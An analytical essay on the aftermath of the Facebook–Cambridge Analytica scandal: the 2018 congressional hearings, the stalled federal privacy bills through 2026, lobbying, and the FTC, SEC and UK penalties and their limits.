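The usual verdict is that elderly politicians who did not understand the internet let Zuckerberg escape accountability. The Associated Press headlined its 2018 report *Zuckerberg faces 'Grandpa' questions from lawmakers*. Facebook's shares rose about 4.5% on the day of the Senate hearing, and The Hill judged that Zuckerberg had emerged from it "largely unscathed".

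The most famous evidence for this verdict is misleading. Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old Utah Republican, asked how Facebook could sustain a business in which users did not pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." Clips of the exchange made Hatch look as if he had never heard of advertising, but the U.S. Senate transcript shows that he was asking a question he knew the answer to, as lawyers do. He had just mocked people who claim to be shocked that free websites make money from their users' data, and had explained that "Nothing in life is free."

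Other members really were confused. ITIF's *Eight Things Congress Doesn't Get About Facebook* (2018) says that several thought Facebook sold its users' data to advertisers, when it actually uses the data to place ads for them. ITIF is a think tank partly funded by technology companies, but it is right about this, and it also says that some members came with well-thought-out questions. The mistake weakened the questioning because it let Zuckerberg repeat, truthfully, that Facebook does not sell data to advertisers, when the scandal was about data that Facebook had given to app developers for free.

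At least eight senators brought up the FTC's 2011 settlement, the most important legal fact in the case, and several understood what it required, so the transcript does not support a charge of general ignorance. The bigger problem was that 41 people asked separate questions for five minutes each, with no plan for who would follow up on an evasive answer. A single lawyer with two hours and Facebook's emails would probably have learned more, but most senators would have had to give up their time on national television, which few politicians would choose to do.

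Facebook also made promises on the record at the hearings. Richard Levick, who runs a public-relations firm that prepares executives for testimony, told the Associated Press that Facebook's real challenge would come afterwards, when people compared its conduct with what Zuckerberg had said. New Mexico later sued over one of those promises, which was to investigate apps and tell everyone affected.

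### What British MPs found

A committee of Britain's House of Commons, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, was running its own inquiry into disinformation. It repeatedly asked Zuckerberg to appear, but he declined, even when members of eight other parliaments joined a session in November 2018, where a chair was left empty for him. British MPs had no practical way to compel an American who stayed out of the country. The committee questioned Wylie, Kogan and Nix. Facebook sent Schroepfer, who said the company had not read the terms of Kogan's app, a fuller answer than Blumenthal had received two weeks earlier.

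The committee then obtained internal Facebook emails because Ted Kramer, an American software developer who was suing Facebook in California, happened to bring them to London. His company had obtained them in the lawsuit, and a court had sealed them. Collins sent an official to Kramer's hotel to demand the emails and warned him that he could face a fine or even prison if he refused. Kramer handed them over, and the committee published about 250 pages on December 5. Congress had legal authority over both Zuckerberg and Facebook's files, so it could have sought the same emails directly.

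The emails revealed some of the special access that Facebook had given to favoured companies and its discussions about tying data to advertising. They were also relevant to Zuckerberg's statement to Wicker in April that Facebook collected the call and text histories of people with Android phones only if they opted in. In the emails, from February 2015, one employee called adding call histories "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective", and another described a way to obtain the data without triggering Android's own permission request. Facebook did not dispute that the emails were genuine, but said that it had still asked users for permission inside its app and that Kramer's side had picked the emails to make it look bad.

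## Why has Congress not passed a general privacy law?

Congress came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Neither the full House nor the Senate ever voted on it. Every serious attempt since 2018 has faced disputes over whether a federal law should displace state laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue (a private right of action). Members of both parties found compromises on these questions, but each time they lost the support of someone who could block the bill.

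### The first bills

In March 2017, a year before the scandal, Congress had voted to weaken privacy protection. Republicans repealed federal rules, not yet in force, that would have made internet providers get customers' consent before selling their browsing histories. No Democrat voted for the repeal. After the scandal, senators proposed several new sets of rules:

- CONSENT Act (April 2018): Markey and Blumenthal introduced this bill on the day Zuckerberg testified to the Senate. It told the FTC to make websites get opt-in consent before they used or shared sensitive information. The bill had in mind such things as health, finances and browsing history, so it might not have covered the page likes that Kogan collected.
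- Klobuchar-Kennedy bill (April 2018): Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wrote this one with Kennedy, a Republican. It required terms of service in plain language, let users opt out of tracking and gave companies 72 hours to tell users about a privacy breach.
- Data Care Act (December 2018): Schatz and 14 other Democrats wanted websites to owe their users duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, much as doctors and lawyers do. A company that shared data would have had to bind the recipient to the same duties and audit it regularly.

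The Data Care Act addressed the actual failure most directly, since Facebook had never inspected what Kogan or Cambridge Analytica held. But the Republican-controlled Senate Commerce Committee did not vote on any of the three bills. Even with a sponsor from each party, Klobuchar and Kennedy's bill got no further when they reintroduced it in 2019 and 2021.

The Honest Ads Act was an older, narrower bill that Klobuchar, Warner and the Republican John McCain had proposed in October 2017. It would have required large websites to keep public records of who paid for political ads. Facebook endorsed it days before the April hearings. House Democrats put a version into a much larger bill on voting and campaign finance, which the House passed in 2019 and 2021. Senate Republicans objected to the larger bill and blocked it both times.

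### Two near misses

For much of 2019, a small group of senators from both parties tried and failed to write a joint privacy bill. Late that year, the two leading members of the Senate Commerce Committee produced rival proposals. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, wanted to leave stronger state laws in place and let people sue. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, circulated a draft that did neither, and the committee did not vote on either proposal.

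Pallone, who by then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 as a compromise with the committee's senior Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and with Wicker. The bill would have preempted most state privacy laws, as Republicans wanted, and given people a limited right to sue, as Democrats wanted. With a list of exceptions, it would also have restricted companies to the data they needed to provide what a customer had asked for. That restriction would have been a serious obstacle to Kogan's app, which collected far more data than a quiz needs.

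The two members who voted against the bill in committee were both California Democrats. That September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and she never scheduled a vote. Cantwell, who now chaired the Senate committee, considered its enforcement too weak and did not take it up either.

In April 2024, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who had become chair of the House committee, announced the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It borrowed heavily from ADPPA, but people could have used its private right of action immediately (Congressional Research Service, 2024), while ADPPA would have made them wait two years. This removed Cantwell's objection but gave Republicans more to dislike. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, said he could not support a bill that empowered trial lawyers or gave the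 FTC so much new authority.

McMorris Rodgers tried to win her party over by removing sections on civil rights and automated decisions. Civil-rights groups withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still opposed the bill. On June 27, 2024, she cancelled the committee's markup, where members would have amended and voted on the bill, minutes before it was due to start. She left Congress the following January.

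### The Republican bill of 2026

House Republicans started over in February 2025 by forming a working group of their own members. Its leader, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, introduced the SECURE Data Act on April 21, 2026. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3. Joyce said his group had been asked to find a consensus "among committee Republicans", and that agreement had been hard in the previous Congress even within one party (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that her party had no part in drafting the bill. Some Republicans had doubts too. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised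 at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask before sharing anyone's data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon wondered what consent meant when he himself scrolled past the policies and clicked "yes".

The bill also limits data collection much less strictly than ADPPA did. A company could collect whatever was "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes it had disclosed. Kogan's terms mentioned research and selling data, so he could have argued that he met this test for the people who took his quiz. It is less clear how the test would apply to their friends, who never saw the terms.

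LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans, and no formal action after the bill was introduced and sent to committee on the same day. As of early December 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee had not voted on the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends in January. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calling the chances of a general law passing in 2026 "vanishingly small".

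Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Pallone is in line to chair the House committee again. He told the June hearing that a compromise like the earlier ones was still possible. But President Trump would have to sign it, and most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats will probably need Republican help.

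The main general bills since 2019 compare as follows:

| Bill | Effect on state laws | Could individuals sue? | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell's bill, 2019 | Stronger state laws survive | Yes, for at least $100 per violation per day | Senate committee, no vote |
| Wicker's draft, 2019 | Displaces them | No | Senate committee, no vote |
| ADPPA, 2022 | Displaces most, with listed exceptions | Yes, after two years, for actual losses | Approved by House committee, no floor vote |
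| APRA, 2024 | Displaces most, with listed exceptions | Yes, immediately, mostly for actual losses | House committee cancelled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Displaces any that "relates to" it | No | House committee, no vote by early December 2026 |

### Should a federal law override the states?

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for businesses that operate across the country. In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the country's largest business lobby argues that differing state laws hurt small firms most because they cannot afford the lawyers. A national law would also cover consumers in the 28 states that had no general privacy law as of June 2026. Tyler Bridegan, who had led privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general, told the June hearing that over half the states had no protection for sensitive data.

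Crenshaw also cites an estimate that a patchwork of state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion. The figure comes from ITIF, the partly industry-funded think tank, and assumes that all 50 states pass different laws, which has not happened so far. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, who supported the SECURE Data Act, testified that 21 of the 22 state laws share the same basic structure, although at least 30 amendments had begun to make them differ. Even with those amendments, the trillion-dollar figure looks too high for the laws that exist.

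Opponents want federal law to set a minimum, or "floor", and let states go further. Fitzgerald (2026) argues for this on behalf of the privacy group EPIC in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*. Most older federal privacy laws, including those on credit reports and video rentals, already work this way, and she says they did not lead to a wave of conflicting state laws. A maximum, or "ceiling", would also stop states from responding to new technology when Congress does not act, and it has not acted for a long time.

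How many state laws a federal privacy law would displace depends largely on one verb. Under section 15 of the SECURE Data Act, no state could enforce a law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". APRA would have displaced only state laws "covered by" its provisions. The Supreme Court has treated "covering" as the narrower term, requiring that federal rules substantially take over the subject of the state law. Crenshaw thinks APRA's wording was too weak for this reason. EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, published a letter in which a coalition objected that even APRA's wording was too strong, since courts would have had to decide case by case which state laws survived.

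Section 15 would give New Mexico residents new rights to see and delete their data, because the state has no general privacy law. But Fitzgerald lists privacy cases brought under general laws against deceptive practices among those the clause could block. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta under such a law over its privacy promises. Meta could at least argue that the next such case "relates to" the federal Act. APRA expressly protected consumer laws of general application, according to American Action Forum's *Where Congress Stands on the American Privacy Rights Act*.

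Fitzgerald opposes the bill and has reason to read the clause broadly. But Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, a law firm's guide for businesses, also warns that the clause could eliminate many claims over data breaches, including those based on judge-made law. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules. They and the FTC would first have to give a company written notice and, Fitzgerald says, 45 days to fix the problem, and could not penalise a company that did so.

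### Should individuals be able to sue?

Supporters of private suits argue that public agencies miss violations, as the FTC did with Facebook before 2018. An agency also has little reason to act when a company ignores one person's request to delete data. Fitzgerald points out that Congress has let people sue under several older privacy laws, including those on credit reports, cable television and driving records.

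Business groups reply that lawyers would collect large fees for cases in which nobody suffered much harm. Crenshaw writes that plaintiffs have filed more than 4,000 suits that apply state wiretapping laws to ordinary website tools such as cookies. These suits are a real burden, although it is unclear from the total how many were frivolous. They also rely on old laws written about telephones. A modern statute with a narrower right to sue might reduce such cases if it displaced those laws, so the business complaint is partly an argument for compromise. Crenshaw also argues that judges in different districts could interpret the same federal law differently, which would bring back some of the inconsistency that preemption was meant to remove.

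The money at stake depends on how a bill measures damages. Cantwell's 2019 bill let anyone who alleged a violation sue for $100 to $1,000 per violation per day, or for their actual losses if those were higher. One violation against each of the 30 million Americans in Kogan's files would have meant at least $3 billion in damages. ADPPA offered only compensation for actual losses and court orders to stop the conduct. That was a much smaller threat to companies, because someone whose page likes ended up with a political consultancy would struggle to prove any loss.

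ADPPA also required people to notify the FTC and their state attorney general before suing, which gave officials a chance to take over the case. The SECURE Data Act allows no private suits, so only the FTC and the state attorneys general can enforce it.

These disagreements are real, but I don't think they are impossible to settle. The best evidence is the 53 to 2 vote.

### How much did lobbying matter?

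Facebook disclosed spending about $11.5 million on federal lobbying in 2017, $12.6 million in 2018, $16.7 million in 2019 and $19.7 million in 2020. Meta's total for 2024 was about $24.4 million. Some of the increase after the scandal may have been an attempt to limit the consequences, but the totals cover every subject, including competition and tax, and Facebook's revenue grew faster than its lobbying between 2017 and 2020. Nor can spending figures show that a particular bill would have passed without the lobbying.

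There is better evidence that lobbying shaped what the bills contain. Fitzgerald traces most of the state laws to a draft that large technology companies first promoted in Washington State in 2019. It failed there, but a lobbyist took a similar bill to a Virginia legislator, and Virginia enacted it in 2021. Over twenty states followed. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky who had wanted a stronger law, said that the state's Chamber of Commerce, informed by companies such as Amazon and AT&T, had worked against it.

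Ashli Watts, the head of that chamber, sat beside Fitzgerald at the June hearing. She agreed that technology companies had been "at the table" but said retailers, restaurants and small firms had been there too, and that the final law had passed unanimously. Both accounts can be true, because legislators can vote unanimously for a weak bill after heavy lobbying against a strong one.

Fitzgerald told the subcommittee that the companies had spread their model so they could present it to Congress as the consensus of the states. Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, denied that the SECURE Data Act originated this way. But Crenshaw makes the consensus argument at length, citing 20 states, governors of both parties and more than 2,500 legislators.

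### An industry that wanted a law

Technology companies had mostly resisted general privacy laws until California passed one in June 2018. Many then decided that a federal law could be less of a problem for them than state laws. Zuckerberg called for new privacy rules in a newspaper article in March 2019. That September, 51 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, asked Congress for a national law that would override state privacy laws.

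Business support probably helped get ADPPA through committee, but it came with conditions. The Chamber wanted full preemption and no private lawsuits, and neither bipartisan bill offered both. A company covered by a weak state law could also wait for a federal bill it liked better.

Delay then made preemption harder to accept. In April 2018, no state had a general privacy law. According to Goodloe, one such law was in force when the House committee voted in July 2022, and five were in April 2024. By June 2026, the SECURE Data Act would have overridden 22 state laws. As people gained more rights under state law, a federal bill had to offer more before their representatives could vote for it.

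### Rivalry, priorities and party quarrels

Many people also blame Cantwell, a committee chair who had her own bill and held up ADPPA. She may well have preferred her own bill, but she had also held the same objection about enforcement since 2019, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much pride influenced her decision. Pelosi's opposition would have kept ADPPA off the House floor in any case. When Cantwell did agree to a bill in 2024, House Republicans stopped it. The main obstacle seems to have been that too many people could each block a bill, rather than the actions of one senator.

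The parties' different complaints about platforms explain less than the 2018 hearings might suggest. Republicans talked about censorship and Democrats about disinformation, which made it nearly impossible to agree on rules for users' posts. But deleting someone's data on request is not a partisan idea, and Kentucky's Republican legislature and Democratic governor agreed on it. The dispute over speech still affected APRA in 2024. Cruz warned that the bill could make the FTC a referee of internet speech, and its civil-rights section, which had passed easily as part of ADPPA, made Republicans less willing to support it.

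Privacy was also rarely urgent. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that Congress was unlikely to put it ahead of the economy, immigration or national security. Few members had to fear losing their seats over it, whatever voters told pollsters. Even so, Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells privacy software, counts 49 federal privacy bills by September 2026.

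### The laws that did pass

Congress has passed narrower technology laws since 2018, and three of them created binding rules:

- Foreign data sales (2024): The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act bars data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. Pallone and McMorris Rodgers wrote it, and the House approved it by 414 to 0.
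- TikTok (2024): A law passed in the same foreign-aid package required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores. President Trump postponed enforcement several times in 2025.
- Intimate images (2025): The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 to 2.

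None of these laws would have stopped Cambridge Analytica, whose parent company was British. They were easier to pass because each dealt with a harm that almost nobody would defend, and none gave individuals a new right to sue or overrode state privacy laws. The laws on data sales and TikTok also passed in the same package as aid to Ukraine and Israel, which many members were determined to approve. Meta supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which required little of it. TikTok lobbied hard against the law aimed at it and lost, so a technology company's opposition is not always enough to block a bill. However, TikTok had Chinese owners, and its American rivals stood to gain from the law.

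Children's online safety has become the most promising route to further rules. The House passed the bipartisan KIDS Act in June 2026, but the Senate had not taken it up by September 1, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). The bill would protect older teenagers' privacy, create a register of data brokers and preempt state law less broadly than the original version. On September 1, a House subcommittee advanced a separate Republican bill that would require parents' consent before platforms process data on children under 16. Pallone said this bill contradicted the bipartisan one.

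## What did regulators impose with the powers they already had?

The FTC imposed the heaviest sanction of any regulator. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to settle with it by paying $5 billion and accepting a new order lasting at least twenty years. The order required Facebook to review and document its privacy decisions in far more detail, but put few limits on what data it could collect or how it could use that data for advertising. Regulators abroad had weaker laws. The British regulator could fine Facebook no more than £500,000, the Australian regulator took almost five years to reach a A$50 million settlement, and the Canadian regulator could not fine the company at all.

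### What the government alleged

The FTC has to refer cases for civil penalties to the U.S. Department of Justice, which sued Facebook on July 24, 2019. The complaint covered much more than Kogan's app. Five of its six counts accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 consent order. Two of these concerned privacy settings that gave users no warning about their friends' apps. A third concerned companies that kept access to friends' data after Facebook said it had ended that access, and a fourth concerned Facebook's habit of being more lenient with developers who brought in money.

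The fifth count was about facial recognition. In April 2018, the month Zuckerberg testified, Facebook published a data policy that said it would recognise people in photos if they had the feature "turned on". But an older version of the feature was on by default for about 60 million users.

The sixth count alleged a new deception, that Facebook had asked people for their phone numbers to text them security codes at login without properly telling them it would also use the numbers to target ads to them.

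The complaint also alleged that Facebook had soon resumed a practice over which it had settled an FTC charge in 2012. The first count of the FTC's original case was that Facebook let people limit their information to "Friends" without telling them that their friends' apps would still get it.

The safeguards in the 2012 order did not stop Facebook from letting a developer's commercial value affect how quickly and severely it punished violations. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook hired as its outside assessor, was checking the company's privacy programme throughout. Facebook never told the assessor about this practice, and none of the assessments mentioned it.

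### How a broken order led to a $5 billion penalty

The FTC could seek a civil penalty only because Facebook was already under the 2012 order. By 2019, each breach of such an order could cost a company up to $42,530. The count about phone numbers carried no civil penalty because it alleged a new violation of Section 5, not a breach of the order.

Counting the breaches was harder. The FTC used the number of times people had viewed Facebook pages containing allegedly deceptive statements, about 900 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019). At the maximum penalty per breach, the total would have been about $38 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. A total that large was no guide to what a judge would award. Judges weigh the harm to the public, the company's gains, its good or bad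 faith, its ability to pay and the need to uphold the FTC's authority.

The settlement worked out to $5.56 per view. The Department of Justice compared this with two contested cases in which courts counted violations in the millions. Dish Network, a satellite television company, paid $2.54 per violation in a 2017 judgment, and Reader's Digest paid about ten cents in 1981. Dish's total of $168 million was the FTC's previous record.

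Against Facebook's size and the number of people involved, the $5 billion looks like this:

| Compared with | The penalty comes to |
|---|---|
| Facebook's revenue in 2018 | 9%, or about 33 days' worth |
| Facebook's after-tax profit in 2018 | Nearly a quarter |
| 210 million Americans with Facebook accounts | $24 each |
| 87 million people whom Kogan's app may have reached | $57 each |
| 30 million people whose data went to Cambridge Analytica | $167 each |

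None of the penalty went to these people, because civil penalties go to the US Treasury. Facebook's share price rose when news of the amount leaked, as MIT Technology Review pointed out. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a bill of between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the leak mostly resolved their uncertainty about the amount. The rise still suggests that investors did not expect the conditions attached to the penalty to hurt the business.

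### How the new order works

The order governs privacy decisions from the engineers up to the board. Before Facebook launches or changes a product, it must carry out a privacy review. If the change poses a material risk, staff must write down what data it collects and why, how users will find out, whether they will have to consent, and which safeguards the company considered and rejected. The order also covers WhatsApp and Instagram.

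Designated compliance officers run the privacy programme and summarise these reviews every quarter for Zuckerberg, an outside assessor and, on request, the FTC. A new committee of independent directors must approve the compliance officers, and only the committee can remove them. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order, and every year that the company as a whole does. He faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

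The assessor still reports every two years, as under the 2012 order, but must now gather and test evidence independently rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can have the assessor replaced.

Other terms require Facebook to cut off outside developers who will not certify that they follow its policies or cannot justify the data they want. Facebook must also report to the government within 30 days of discovering that anyone has obtained the data of 500 or more users in breach of its policies. That rule would have required it to report Kogan's transfer by January 2016, more than two years before it publicly acknowledged what he had done.

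The order took effect in April 2020, after Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement. It will last until 2040, but a new complaint alleging that Facebook had broken it would restart the twenty-year term.

Kelly called the alleged conduct "stunning" in his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) and wrote that he might have chosen different remedies after a trial. But he had to decide only whether the FTC's deal with Facebook was reasonable and in the public interest, and he thought it met that "modest bar". He added that the case raised doubts about whether US privacy laws were adequate, which he considered mainly a matter for Congress. EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) also notes his warning that he might be less deferential if the FTC accused Facebook again.

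### What the order left alone

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to take and what to do with it, provided it kept records. He compared this to making carmakers write down the pros and cons of seat belts rather than install them. He argued that Facebook had broken the 2012 order because its advertising business rewarded it for collecting data, and that the new order left that incentive in place.

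One of the three commissioners who voted for the deal largely accepted this description. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said the order put "speed bumps" in Zuckerberg's path. She shared some of the public's worries about how companies collect data and make money from it, but thought Congress should set the rules for all companies, rather than have them set through an order against one. She asked Congress for a general privacy law and for the power to penalise first violations, but it has passed neither.

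Chopra wanted limits on Facebook alone. He argued that the FTC could reopen its 2012 order to add them, and that the courts would give its decision considerable deference. Wilson was right that the FTC could not legislate for the industry through one settlement, but that does not quite answer Chopra's argument.

Chopra considered how the order would apply to Facebook's announced plan to connect Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp. He predicted that the company would have to describe the plan's risks but would not have to reduce them or ask users for consent. Facebook began linking Messenger with Instagram's messaging service in September 2020, five months after the order took effect.

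He also doubted that the new board committee could restrain Zuckerberg, who held nearly 60% of the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg could not remove a member mid-term on his own, because that took two-thirds of the votes, but he could decline to re-elect members when their terms ended. The committee could not veto management's actions.

The government also gave up every claim that Facebook had broken the 2012 order before the settlement, including claims over breaches the government did not know about. It gave up every consumer-protection claim under Section 5 that the FTC knew of before June 12, 2019. Both releases covered the company's officers and directors. Chopra could not find any earlier FTC order with such a broad release.

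The government told Kelly that, after a long investigation, it knew of no further violations. If that was true, it gave up little by releasing the claims it knew about. The release of unknown breaches is harder to defend, because nobody could say what the public was giving up, and a company that had hidden a problem would benefit more than one that had disclosed it. The releases bound only the federal government, and states and private plaintiffs continued to sue.

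### Should the FTC have gone to court instead?

FTC chairman Joe Simons said the agency's limited authority meant its "only real choice here was to take a historic settlement", according to ThinkProgress. The majority argued that the deal brought in far more than a court would have awarded, and years sooner, according to a hostile column in the Los Angeles Times (2019).

Judge Kelly saw no reason to doubt that the penalty was more than the FTC would have won at trial. Facebook told him it was "orders of magnitude greater" than anything the FTC could reasonably have won. Meta argued much the same in April 2024, when the FTC was trying to change the order. The company had something to gain from the argument both times, because in 2020 it wanted Kelly to approve the deal and in 2024 it wanted to hold the FTC to it.

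Chopra replied that the majority should instead have compared the penalty with what Facebook gained by breaking the law. He argued that a penalty should exceed that gain, or the company might still profit from the violation. When Google broke an FTC order in 2012, it paid $22.5 million, more than five times its estimated gain of $4 million. The majority cited no estimate of Facebook's gain. Chopra thought it was probably well above $5 billion, but he gave no calculation either. His fellow dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, noted that Facebook's yearly revenue had grown from $5 billion to more than $55 billion during the alleged violations. Most of that growth would presumably have happened anyway, so it doesn't show how much Facebook gained from them.

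Two later events bear on this argument, one against Chopra and one in his favor. Chopra had counted on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency used to make companies hand over their gains. In April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) did not allow this. A case begun in 2019 might still have been running then, in which case the FTC would have had to rely on a separate provision about breached orders. In his favor, a judge in New Mexico, a state with about two million people, imposed the $25 billion penalty after a trial. The penalty rests on state law and may not survive Meta's appeal, but it makes the majority's confidence about what a court would do look less justified than it did in 2019.

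The dissenters' best point concerned Zuckerberg, who could have been personally liable for breaches of the 2012 order because an FTC order binds a company's officers as well as the company. Chopra believed the FTC already had enough evidence to take him to trial, and Slaughter would also have sued both him and Facebook. Chopra wrote that Facebook had resisted handing over documents from Zuckerberg's files, and that the majority cited no occasion when anyone had questioned him or another Facebook executive under oath. The FTC regularly charged the heads of small companies in privacy cases, and it charged Nix on the same day that it released Zuckerberg from liability.

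The majority replied that Zuckerberg's certifications would make him personally accountable in future. That is a real change, but it doesn't show what he knew in the past. Kamala Harris had asked him in April 2018 who decided not to tell users about Kogan, and the FTC closed its case without publishing an answer. The releases later mattered to shareholders, some of whom claimed that Facebook had paid extra to protect him.

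### Did Facebook behave differently?

When the judge approved the deal, Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, said it had "already brought fundamental changes to our company", according to ETCentric's *Judge Greenlights Facebook's $5B Agreement with the FTC* (2020). Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, which is more than the $5 billion penalty.

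In November 2021, Facebook shut down its system for recognising faces in photos and deleted the stored facial data of more than a billion people. The FTC's order was only part of the reason. It had required Facebook to get consent before expanding its use of the technology, but had not required a shutdown. Facebook had also recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data.

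In May 2023, the FTC ordered Meta to "show cause", meaning to explain why the agency should not tighten its existing order against the company. The FTC said the new assessor had found serious gaps in Meta's privacy programme. It also accused Meta of letting some apps keep receiving data about people who had not used them for 90 days, despite promising in 2018 to cut such apps off. And it said flaws in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let children talk to people their parents had not approved. Meta denied misleading parents. It had told the FTC about two technical errors in Messenger Kids before the 2019 settlement, so it could argue that the agency had already settled the matter.

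The proposed changes were much closer to what Chopra had wanted. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the FTC wanted to stop Meta from using minors' data to target advertisements or feed its algorithms. It also would have barred Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. The plan would have extended the limits on facial recognition as well, according to KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says*.

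None of this was in force three and a half years later. Meta and the government have spent that time arguing over who has the power to change the FTC's order. The 2019 settlement consisted of an order from Kelly's court, which imposed the penalty, and an attached FTC order, which contained the privacy duties. Meta argues that Kelly's court controls the whole settlement. The government replies that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court, and that Meta knew this when it negotiated the deal.

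Kelly first ruled that he had no jurisdiction. Meta then sued separately, claiming, among other things, that the FTC could not constitutionally act as both investigator and judge. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, refused to halt the FTC's proceedings during that suit. It found that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed (Mehrotra, 2024).

In January 2025, the FTC rejected Meta's objections and decided that it had the power to modify the order. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He was a Republican commissioner and became the agency's chairman that month, which helps explain why the case continued after the change of president.

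Meta did better in its first case, where the appeals court in May 2025 overturned Kelly's ruling that he had no jurisdiction and told him to re-examine the FTC's attempt to change the deal (Perlman, *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal*, 2025). In April 2026, the government was opposing Meta's renewed request to stop the FTC from reopening the deal (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). By mid-November, Meta's lawyer was still telling a federal judge in Washington that his court had exclusive jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

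This history suggests that reopening the 2012 order, as Chopra preferred in 2019, would also have been slow. But it might have been simpler, because that order was the FTC's alone, and Meta's present argument depends on the court-approved settlement that replaced it.

### The case about investors

The SEC filed its case on the same day as the FTC. The SEC alleged that Facebook had told shareholders in its reports that developers might misuse data, when the company knew that Kogan already had. Facebook paid $100 million to settle, without admitting or denying the allegations.

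The SEC's *Complaint* (2019) describes how the people writing Facebook's reports were not told what other employees knew about Kogan. Before each earnings announcement, Facebook held meetings at which staff were supposed to raise anything that might need disclosing. Several employees who knew about Kogan attended, but the subject never came up. Facebook also didn't tell its auditors or the outside lawyers who advised it on disclosure. When it announced the problem in March 2018, its shares fell from about $185 to $159 within a week, which is good evidence that investors would have wanted to know.

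The SEC did not have to prove that Facebook meant to deceive, because it chose charges that required only negligence. The $100 million penalty was less than 16 hours of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The SEC also asked for a court order forbidding Facebook to break the same securities laws again, which added little to what the laws already required. Facebook had begun to mention Cambridge Analytica in its reports after the story broke, so the settlement's main effect was the penalty.

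### Cambridge Analytica and its people

Kogan, Nix and Cambridge Analytica paid the FTC nothing. The agency accused them of lying directly to people, but it could not seek a penalty because none of them had been under an earlier order. Kogan and Nix accepted orders that barred them from misrepresenting how they collected or used personal data and required them to destroy any such data they still had. In December 2019, the FTC imposed similar duties on Cambridge Analytica, which had already stopped doing business.

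Britain added two sanctions. In January 2019, a court fined SCL Elections £15,000 for ignoring the ICO's demand that it give an American professor, David Carroll, the data it held about him. The fine did not get Carroll his data. In 2020, Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running British companies. The Insolvency Service sought the ban under company law because he had let SCL's businesses offer potentially unethical services, such as bribery stings and campaigns to discourage voting. The ban had nothing to do with Facebook data.

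### Britain, Australia and Canada

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum under Britain's 1998 data-protection law. Facebook earned that much in about six minutes. The 1998 law applied because the conduct took place before a new law took effect in May 2018, two months after the scandal broke. The new law allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 revenue.

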